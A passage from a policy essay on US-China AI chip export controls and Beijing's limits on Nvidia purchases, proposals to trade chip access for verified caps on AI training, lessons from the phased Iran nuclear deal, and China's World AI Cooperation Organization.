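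Lutnick's remark had a serious policy behind it. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, and each H20 sold in China may be a sale that Huawei doesn't make. Lutnick was also answering Americans who wondered why their government would sell AI chips to a rival at all. But the reason that reassured them insulted China, and "addicted" was an especially bad choice of word because Britain fought China in the nineteenth century partly to keep selling it opium.

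The explanation also made buying an H20 politically damaging, in the way that giving in usually is. The US government had made no compliance demand, but a Chinese company that bought the chip was now doing what a US cabinet secretary had said he wanted it to do.

The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found the remarks "insulting". According to Engadget's summary of the story, *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, China's internet regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s until it had finished a security review, and the state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Both notices were informal, and the account comes from unnamed sources. Notebookcheck reports that the regulator gave its instruction within a week of the remarks and cited security, which was also the stated reason for summoning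 Nvidia on 31 July over alleged tracking functions.

Nvidia had agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chips sold in China. By late August some Chinese customers had licences, but sales had not resumed. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Stock Is 'Clear Buying Opportunity'* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical issues subsided. The government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*.

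### The H200s in Hong Kong

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, was among those who argued that such sales would discourage Huawei from trying harder to catch up. McGuire, the former Biden official who wants tighter controls, called the chips "the one thing holding China back in AI" (Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*).

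The Commerce Department published the terms in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them:

- Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Making them could not reduce the supply for American customers.
- Buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
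- A third party had to test the chips in the United States, where they also incurred the 25 per cent tariff.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing reacted much more calmly to the H200 than it had to the H20. Its foreign ministry said only that China valued cooperation with the United States, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Regulators asked the big technology companies how many chips they needed. One proposal, reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), would have required companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200.

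But few H200 chips reached mainland China. In July 2026 The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training AI models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (running a model after training). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would have been about a sixth of the stock in Hong Kong.

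Chinese buyers still wanted H200 chips. At the end of October, an eight-chip server sold unofficially in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times its price a year earlier.

Export controls barely came up when Xi visited Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the US had taken national security controls "off the table" and that China left the subject out of its list of eight results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributed this to Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips.

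### The rule of 16 November

Chinese companies could also rent American chips. A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia that never enter China. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service did not fall under its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

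On 16 November the department released a rule to restrict this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad, and data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil would also require a licence, but American companies that file reports would be exempt.

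The timing was awkward because Trump left for Asia to meet Xi only hours later. Bessent had pushed for action for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). A scandal then helped him, as Huang had just resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

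Officials accused Lutnick's department of delaying action against Megaspeed. Trump defended him, saying that acting sooner could have caused a "blow-up with China" (Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*). He added, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." His administration released the rule the same day.

On 17 November China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Both governments still kept the Shenzhen summit friendly two days later.

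Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company itself had chosen to stop shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but gave no reason. These products had brought in $2.4 billion the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Trump told Fox News from Shenzhen that he would let China buy Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, in "two years or three years", when Nvidia had something better. He called the chips already on offer "semi-obsolete". On 23 November, reporters asked China's foreign ministry whether the country was in talks to buy less advanced chips. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said Beijing had already made its position on export controls clear.

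On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain". Gulf News' *Beijing hits back at Washington's chip export restrictions* notes that he spoke hours after Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated, testified to Congress about chip smuggling. Beijing was therefore complaining that Washington kept chips from Chinese companies only weeks after reports that 600,000 chips were awaiting Beijing's own approval. These positions are compatible because China wanted to decide for itself which chips its companies could use, and objected to the United States making that decision.

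### Affront, security or protection?

Beijing may have held back because its officials felt insulted, feared American hardware, or wanted customers for Chinese chips. Each motive would lead to a somewhat different pattern of behavior.

| Motive | Pattern to expect | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affront | Purchases fall after an insult and recover when relations improve | Officials discouraged H20 orders after Lutnick's remark, but still held back H200s after friendly summits in May and September 2026 |
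| Security fears | The strictest limits fall on sensitive users | Beijing barred government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips, but companies trained models on them abroad |
| Protection | Imports are allowed where Chinese chips fall short | Officials preferred H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference |

Most of the evidence that Beijing took offense concerns the summer of 2025. Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips for several years, and Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* says only that the remark intensified the effort. A remark in one interview can't easily explain a policy that lasted another 16 months. Officials who already wanted companies to buy from Huawei may also have found the insult convenient, since it let them blame Washington for the shortage.

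Security fears could be about a hidden way to track a chip or shut it down, or about Washington cutting off the supply. A government seriously worried about tracking or shutdown would hardly want its best AI companies to train models on the same hardware abroad. Washington had cut off the supply without notice in April 2025, and the November rule did something similar to rented chips. A government that fears another cutoff has a good security reason to protect its own chipmakers, so it is hard to tell whether security or protectionism is the motive.

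The H200 figures fit best with the idea that China was protecting its own chipmakers. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of the domestic AI server market in 2026. But protection also kept chips from Chinese customers who needed them. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips that year, far fewer than customers wanted. The Hong Kong stock was four-fifths that size, and its chips were still better for training than Chinese ones.

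A large order for a weaker product may help to show why Beijing has limited H200 purchases. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which Nvidia makes within the American limits. If Beijing lets them all in, fear of hidden functions would seem a poor explanation, because Nvidia makes both products. Protecting Chinese chipmakers would also seem less likely as a motive, since a less powerful card competes more directly with Chinese chips. Something about the H200 sales themselves, perhaps the publicity or the American government's cut, would then be a more likely explanation. If Beijing blocks the cards, protection and security both remain possible. A published security review with technical findings would be evidence for security, and a rise in H200 approvals whenever Huawei's production fell short would be evidence for protection.

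Beijing's reason for refusing the chips affects what they are worth in a bargain. If Beijing was mainly offended, it might accept the same chips from a more tactful government. If it was mainly protecting Huawei, offering more chips would add little to R, the relief in the acceptance rule, because Beijing had already refused chips with no AI limit attached. Rented computing might be worth more. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit* reports that China had chosen to rely on rented computing and domestic chips instead of importing large numbers of H200s.

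### Chips in exchange for commitments

None of the January conditions required a Chinese company to test its models or limit its training runs. Washington may have got something else in return for allowing H200 sales. The decision followed trade negotiations in which China's control of rare earths gave it considerable leverage, so the sales probably helped to ease trade tensions. Trump attached no condition to his suggestion about Blackwells except the passage of time.

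Cullen O'Keefe proposed a more deliberate exchange in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international controls. Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with other countries, and use their control over the chip supply to stop countries outside the group from undercutting those commitments. The shared benefits and the chip restrictions would both give countries a reason to join and accept the rules.

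This offer would suit a country without its own AI industry better than it would suit China. China would be joining a club its rival had founded and earning access to technology it was already trying to build.

Later plans also use chips as an incentive, but do not propose a full exchange with China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) does not expect China to take part, and MIRI's draft treaty would let the United States refuse to sell.

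China would also need to believe that the chips would keep coming. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington stopped H20 sales, resumed them, allowed H200 sales and restricted chip rentals. Under the acceptance rule, an offer of relief with R = 8 and q = 0.3 is worth 2.4, while an offer with R = 4 and q = 0.7 is worth 2.8. American negotiators might therefore do better to offer fewer chips on terms that later officials could not easily cancel.

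### A staged exchange

The following scheme is illustrative, and its quantities are invented. The United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and an agency controlled by neither country checks both. Each time the agency certifies a step, the United States issues another class of licence.

| Stage | What triggers it | What Washington licenses | What reverses it |
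| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | Both governments list every data centre with more than 750 H100s or the equivalent | Chinese companies may rent up to 50,000 H200s abroad | Inspectors find an unlisted Chinese site that Beijing doesn't explain within 30 days, and rentals stop after 90 days' notice |
| Inspection | Inspectors count chips at 20 random sites in each country, and the counts match the lists to within 2 per cent | Nvidia may sell 50,000 H200s to China every six months | China refuses a visit or leaves a mismatch unexplained for 60 days, and Washington withholds the next batch |
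| Records | A year of checked logs shows no run above the cap in either country | Chinese companies may rent Blackwells under one-year licences | The agency confirms a Chinese run above the cap, no licence is renewed, and rentals end after 90 days' notice |

China also needs a remedy, because a new commerce secretary could otherwise cancel the chip sales while keeping the inspections. If the agency certifies a step and Washington hasn't issued the licence 60 days later, Beijing may suspend inspections until the licence is issued. If an American company broke the cap, China would no longer be bound by it either.

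Both leaders can also use the agency's certificate to give a better account of the sales than Lutnick did. Beijing can tell its public that both countries passed the same inspection and that Washington then lifted a restriction it should never have imposed. An American president can say that no chip left the United States until inspectors had counted China's. These accounts differ in tone but don't contradict each other on the facts, which should help when each public hears the other's.

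Congress could still block Blackwell sales to China. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren had got their AI Overwatch Act into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill, and The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that its supporters want to bar these sales for at least 18 months. Trump's promise is also uncertain because his term ends in January 2029, and only the two-year version of the promise falls within it.

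### Chips that nobody can take back

Critics of such an exchange can object that it gives China more of the computing power the agreement is meant to limit. By the arithmetic in MIRI's draft, a run at the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 27 million hours on an H100, and the November rule treats an H200 as about equal to an H100. A single batch of 50,000 H200s could therefore reach the cap in about 22 days. If China then expelled the inspectors, Washington could cancel later batches, but those 50,000 chips would keep working.

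Each delivery also leaves the United States with less to withhold. If it plans to sell six batches, China would lose five by cheating after the first but none by cheating after the last. American officials can foresee this, so they would hesitate to send the last batch, and China would have reason to doubt that it would arrive. A government that trusts neither its rival nor the inspectors would reasonably prefer to keep all its chips at home.

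Renting avoids much of this problem because the hardware stays in a third country and the operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. The November rule shows that Washington can regulate such arrangements even after the chips have left the United States, but it also shows Beijing that Washington could withdraw access. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The easier relief is to withdraw, the less the other side will concede in return. To try to limit this effect, the illustration includes 90 days' notice and makes withdrawal depend on the agency's finding instead of a decision in Washington.

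Selling older chips gives up less, because newer ones soon overtake them. It also raises the "fourth best" problem, since Beijing would be accepting a limit in return for goods that an American president had called semi-obsolete. A fixed rule might be less insulting, such as making any chip eligible three years after its release as long as inspections were up to date. Washington would not have to announce how far down the list China ranked. The rule would also ease the last-batch problem, because new chips would keep becoming eligible. But if Washington sells China Blackwells in two or three years regardless, as Trump suggested, it won't be able to get limits in return for that generation.

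If a licence covers only buying or renting chips, China loses future access when it lapses but keeps the chips it has bought. If the chip itself needs a current licence to run, as Bill Foster wants, Washington could in effect take back chips China had already bought. Beijing would find that very hard to accept, even if the agency controlled the licences.

There is also a case for using this leverage soon. If Chinese chips are improving quickly, China will concede less each year for access to American ones. McGuire and other supporters of tight controls would answer that the leverage grows as long as China falls further behind. Hindustan Times reports that China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips and that computing shortages have repeatedly slowed its AI companies. DeepSeek was training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips in November 2026. If V5 is competitive,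 China will have less reason to accept a limit in exchange for American chips than it had when Lutnick gave his interview.

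## Phased sanctions relief in the Iran nuclear deal

No government has yet traded chips for verified limits on AI, but a similar trade was made with Iran, which received sanctions relief for verified limits on its uranium enrichment. Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States reached an interim accord with Iran's government in Geneva in November 2013 and a full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna in July 2015. Iran's government accepted limits it had resisted for years and told its public that it had won. The United States pulled out of the JCPOA less than two and a half years after the main relief began.

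### A small exchange first

The interim accord ran for six months and the parties could renew it. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, agreed to dilute or convert its 20 per cent stock, and gave IAEA inspectors daily access to Natanz and Fordow, its two enrichment plants. In return the powers stopped trying to cut Iran's oil exports further and suspended sanctions on its petrochemicals, gold trade and car industry.

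The sanctions relief was small. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Secretary Kerry's Remarks After P5+1 Talks in Geneva* (2013), over six months Iran would recover $4.2 billion of its own oil money and might earn another $1.5 billion from exports, while the oil sanctions still in force would cost it more than $25 billion. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, called the relief "limited and, perhaps most importantly, reversible". If either side cheated, the other would lose little, and if both kept their promises for six months, each would have a reason to risk more.

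The wording also made the limits easier for Iran to defend. In the text, reprinted as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, both sides' steps are "voluntary measures", and several of Iran's are phrased as its own decisions. The most important one, for example, begins "Iran announces that it will not enrich uranium over 5%".

### The right to enrich

Iran insisted that the NPT gave it a right to enrich uranium, and the United States denied this. Davenport explains in *Myths and Misconceptions* that the treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology but neither grants nor denies a right to enrich. Other members, including Argentina and Brazil, had interpreted the treaty much as Iran did. Any other member could have claimed the right if Washington had conceded it to Iran, but Iran would have accepted a lower status than other members without nuclear weapons if it had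 given up its claim.

A few days before the accord, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said Iran's right to enrich uranium "does not need recognition" because it already followed from the NPT, and that Iran expected only respect for it, according to Common Dreams' *Iran Nukes Talks Make Progress Despite Israeli Objections* (2013). This made the dispute easier to resolve, because the Americans could now refuse to recognise the right without embarrassing him.

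The accord never applied the word "right" to enrichment itself. One sentence provided that Iran would enjoy its "right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the NPT, and a separate sentence provided that a final deal would include "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits".

Each government emphasised the part of the document that supported its position. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians on television that the country would keep enriching, and added, "Whoever wants can make his own interpretation of this right" (RFE/RL). Kerry said the same day that the document recognised no right to enrich and that any future enrichment would depend on mutual agreement. Davenport calls Iran's claims that the right was recognised inaccurate, because accepting that a programme exists is different from accepting a right to it. She is correct about the wording, but Iran also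 needed to keep its centrifuges, and it did.

Both sides claimed victory publicly, where people in the other country could hear them. In a public letter to the Supreme Leader, quoted by the Washington Institute, Rouhani wrote that "Big powers came to the conclusion that sanctions and pressure would not work". Kerry said the sanctions had brought Iran to the table. When the White House published a fact sheet on the accord, Iran's foreign ministry called it "a one-sided interpretation", according to EA WorldView. Koo and Quek's trade war experiments suggest that such claims do harm in the other country. They probably did some harm in this case, but not enough to prevent a fuller deal 20 months later.

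The deal's negotiators seem to have noticed the problem. They included a promise that senior officials would support the deal "in their public statements". A footnote limited the American promise to members of the administration, so it did not cover Congress.

### The limits and the order of steps

In 2015 the parties turned "practical limits" into numbers. The main ones come from E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015). (E3/EU+3 is a diplomatic name for the six powers, whose talks the European Union coordinated.)

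| Subject | Limit | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges at Natanz | 5,060 first-generation machines | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Fordow | No uranium enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |

Iran could keep another 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow as long as they did not enrich uranium, for a total of 6,104. In 2013, Kerry had put Iran's total at 19,000. The agreement described the limits as part of Iran's "own long-term enrichment and enrichment R&D plan" and said that the powers would treat its programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. Another clause said that the deal set no precedent, to reassure governments worried about what others might demand.

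The steps followed a fixed order:

- **Adoption Day.** The UN Security Council endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015, and it came into effect 90 days later, on 18 October. Iran then removed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete.
- **Implementation Day.** On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had done all this. The same day the EU ended its main economic sanctions over the nuclear programme, the United States stopped applying its own, and the earlier UN sanctions resolutions lapsed.
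- **Transition Day.** By October 2023 the EU was to end its remaining nuclear sanctions, the US administration was to ask Congress to repeal sanctions laws, and Iran was to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol on wider inspections.
- **Termination Day.** In October 2025 the Security Council's resolution was to expire, and with it the Council's special treatment of Iran.

Under the deal's text, relief would come "simultaneously" with the IAEA's report, so Rouhani could present it as an exchange. In practice, Iran had to do three months of work first, some of it hard to undo. But relief depended on an international agency's finding, so Washington could not simply declare itself unsatisfied.

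The sanctions relief from the EU and the United States was less equal than it looked. The EU would "terminate" its sanctions, but the United States would only "cease the application" of many sanctions Congress had written into law. President Barack Obama did this with waivers, which a later president could decline to renew.

### Snapback

Any permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, and the Americans and Europeans expected Russia or China to do so if Iran cheated. The negotiators avoided this problem by changing what the Council would vote on.

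A participant with a complaint would first take it to a Joint Commission, which included Iran. Foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board could then consider it. If the dispute remained unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council, which would vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief. Unless the Council adopted that resolution within 30 days, the old UN sanctions would return. An American, British or French veto would therefore be enough to bring the sanctions back, and Russia could not use its veto to block them. Without extensions, the full process took 65 days.

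This procedure, called snapback, made it safer for Western governments to offer relief, because they could tell their critics that they would not need Russia's consent to withdraw it. It also made the relief less secure for Iran, since one hostile government could end UN relief even if everyone else thought Iran was complying. Iran could use the complaints procedure too, but taking its case to the Council would have brought back the sanctions on Iran. Its only real remedy was to stop complying, which the agreement allowed any participant to do if the complaints procedure failed to settle what that participant considered a serious breach. Iran put on record that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for stopping.

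### Compliance, banks and withdrawal

The IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within the main limits, although in 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded the permitted amount of heavy water, which some reactors use.

Iran's oil exports recovered quickly, but most large European banks stayed away. The United States still had sanctions on Iran over terrorism, missiles and human rights, and still kept most Iranian business out of the dollar system. Banks also remembered that BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay American authorities almost $9 billion for breaking sanctions on Iran and other countries. Iranian officials complained that they had received relief on paper only. The agreement obliged the powers to publish guidance on what companies could now do, and Kerry met European bankers in 2016 to reassure them. But he could not order them to lend, and they knew an American election was coming.

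On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. He objected to the expiry dates and to the absence of limits on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The United States could restore its own sanctions without snapback, and had done so by November. Those sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most big European companies left Iran, although their governments stayed in the deal. When Washington tried to use snapback in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that a country that had quit the deal could not invoke it.

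Iran kept to the limits for about another year, hoping the Europeans would make up for the lost trade. It then broke them one at a time, usually announcing each step in advance and offering to reverse it if the relief returned. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on stockpile and enrichment level, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent.

The Biden administration tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran's demands included a guarantee that the next president would not leave the deal again, which Biden could not give. By May 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,247 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 408 kilograms at 60 per cent, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iran rules out removal of enriched uranium*. The 2015 limit was about 203 kilograms of uranium, excluding the fluorine in the compound, so the stockpile was roughly 45 times the limit.

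### Snapback in 2025 and the 2026 memorandum

After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and kept inspectors out of the damaged plants. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before the option expired. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China called this invalid but could not block it with their vetoes. The procedure worked as its drafters intended, but it did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites.

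The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war. On 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end it. This deal was also phased, but put much more of the relief at the beginning. Under the text in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), Washington would immediately allow Iranian oil exports, start lifting its naval blockade and make frozen Iranian money available. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz to commercial ships. Talks on the nuclear programme and the remaining sanctions would begin only once these steps were under way, leaving enrichment to a final deal.

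An American official described the relief as a "dial" that Washington would turn up as Iran behaved better (KQ2, *US releases official agreement with Iran*, 2026). That description makes Iran sound subordinate. Pezeshkian spoke of "mutual respect", while Vice President JD Vance insisted that Iran had received no unilateral benefits. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that critics in both American parties still saw the early relief and vague nuclear promises as a win for Iran.

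The ceasefire broke down two weeks after it was announced, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back. Negotiators discussed a new phased deal in September, but each side wanted concessions before it gave up its own leverage, according to Reuters' *US, Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz and end US blockade* (2026). A phased deal required one side to go first, and neither government trusted the other enough to do so. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what use an agreement would be if the other side violated it two months later (Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*). On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*).

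### Acceptance and survival

The design of the 2013 and 2015 agreements probably helped Iran accept them, but it was not the only cause. Sanctions were hurting Iran, and voters had elected Rouhani in 2013 after he promised to ease the country's isolation. The most important concession was that the powers let Iran keep enriching. Wording about rights would have achieved very little if Iran had had to dismantle every centrifuge. In November 2026 Washington was demanding a written promise not to resume enrichment, and the talks were stuck. In 2013 and 2015, though, once the powers had accepted a limited programme, the wording let each government defend it at home without adopting the other's account.

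It is harder to decide whether the same wording doomed the deal. The parties never settled whether Iran should be free to enrich on a large scale in the long run. They agreed instead on limits that would expire, and Trump's complaint about the expiry dates partly reflected that unresolved disagreement. The 2026 memorandum deferred the question again.

However, the ambiguity caused little trouble while the limits were in force. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched above 3.67 per cent without knowing whether Iran has a right to enrich it. After the United States left, Iran and the other five powers kept working with the same text for at least a year. The change of president explains the timing of the American withdrawal much better than the ambiguity does, because neither the wording nor the IAEA's findings had changed. Vagueness did more damage in the clauses on relief, where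 Washington promised "best efforts" to let Iran enjoy the full benefit but nobody had defined how much banking or trade that meant.

The election contributed to the deal's undoing, but the deal's designers also bear some responsibility. Obama could not have won the two-thirds of the Senate needed for a treaty, so he relied on his own powers. That let Washington accept the agreement but also made it easy to abandon, and his successor used the same powers to undo it.

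The limits on enrichment level and stockpile were meant to last 15 years from January 2016, a period with four American presidential elections. If the deal had a three in four chance of surviving each election, its chance of surviving all four would be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. In the original example of the acceptance rule, cutting the political cost to 2 raised the total to +1, so the government accepted. If q is 0.32 instead of 0.6, the total becomes 4 + 1.6 − 4 − 2 = −0.4, and the government refuses despite the better wording.

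### From sanctions to chips

An AI agreement could set an exact limit while leaving the disputed principle unresolved, as the Iran deal did. Beijing could announce a cap on training runs as part of its own safety plan, and Washington could license chips, without either government saying whether the export controls had been legitimate. The cap would have to be as precise as the Iran deal's 3.67 per cent limit on uranium enrichment. A small first exchange, lasting perhaps six months, would also make sense for two governments with little reason to trust each other.

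Iran's trouble with the banks suggests that an AI agreement should measure relief by what China receives, such as chips delivered or computing hours made available. A licence to sell 50,000 chips is worth little if the manufacturer decides the business is too risky, or if a data centre in Malaysia turns away Chinese customers because it expects the rules to change. The agreement could not treat chips that Beijing itself held up at the border as a shortfall, or China could create a shortage and then complain about it.

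Snapback would work poorly for AI limits. The UN has no old chip sanctions on China to restore, and the US can already tighten its own controls without anyone's approval. The process is also too slow. By the earlier arithmetic, 50,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 22 days, while snapback took 65 days. Iran could return to compliance by diluting its uranium or shipping it abroad, but a government can copy a finished model, and no inspector could be sure of finding every copy.

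China would be better placed than Iran to punish a broken promise. An AI limit would bind American companies too, so China could respond to a cancelled licence by resuming large training runs. It could also restrict rare earth exports. An American president would therefore have a stronger reason to maintain the relief than Trump had in 2018.

Beijing would already be wary of American promises. China was one of the six powers that negotiated the JCPOA with Iran, and its diplomats saw a new American president abandon the deal while inspectors were still reporting Iranian compliance. They would probably discount any relief from chip export controls that rested on a president's authority alone. An act of Congress would be more convincing, but in December 2026 Congress was working on laws to tighten those controls.

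## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and shared roles at the UN

China was one of the six powers that negotiated with Iran, and so helped to write the limits Iran accepted. It wants to help write AI rules too, and since 2025 it has been setting up an international organisation in Shanghai. A role in writing a limit might make it politically easier to accept, because critics can't easily accuse a government of surrendering to a rule it helped to write. But the Shanghai organisation does not limit AI, so most of the evidence on whether such roles work comes from older treaties.

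### What China founded

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. Vladimir Putin backed the idea in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists the signatories as China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries.

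WAICO's broad stated aims include widening cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter, improving access to AI, and promoting safe and ethical systems. Interfax lists more practical tasks, such as aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. Kazakhstan's summary, in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, adds that the organisation deals only with civilian AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

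The agreement creates a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. As its signatories describe it, the agreement sets no limit on frontier AI (the most capable models), and none of the tasks they list involves inspections, penalties or a ceiling on training. However, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, raises the possibility that WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty.

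By November the agreement had 38 signatories, with Iran and Vietnam among the later ones. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, report that China was the first to ratify it and that its foreign ministry was still working to get the organisation running. It is unclear whether the agreement was legally in force by the end of the year. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date the agreement took effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so it may have taken effect then only for Russia.

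Asia Times reported that China had also "forged AI partnerships with 28 nations" at the Shanghai conference. The article named no separate agreements, and WAICO had 28 founding signatories besides China, so the partnerships are almost certainly those countries' WAICO memberships.

### An invitation to Washington

No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO. The EU may have stayed out because it already has a binding AI law whose approach is probably incompatible with WAICO's, according to Ludovika, a Hungarian university's commentary site. Beijing still invited the European Commission to join, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. By then, the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains AI depends on. Some countries have joined both Chinese-led and American-backed initiatives. Kazakhstan, a founding member of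 WAICO, also signed up to an American-backed scheme in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*.

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO as well (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). An American president who accepted would face the same problem that Beijing has with American proposals, because he would be joining a body that China proposed and that is based in its largest city. He would also be sitting alongside Iran, whose delegate at WAICO's first summit blamed the American and Israeli use of AI for the deaths of 168 students in an Iranian school (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). The leading role that makes WAICO's rules easy for China to accept also makes them hard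 for the United States to accept.

Without the United States, WAICO is a poor place to agree a limit. Few members besides China train models near the frontier, so a cap on training would bind China almost alone. WAICO could be more useful if the United States adopted a cap under American law and China adopted the same cap through WAICO. Xi could then tell the Chinese public that the rule came from Shanghai. The two governments would still need to agree on the size of the cap and on who checks compliance.

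### Two resolutions and a scientific panel

In 2024 the United States and China each led one AI resolution at the UN General Assembly and co-sponsored the other's, so neither looked like a follower. In March the Assembly adopted the American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted the Chinese resolution, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, with the United States among the co-sponsors.

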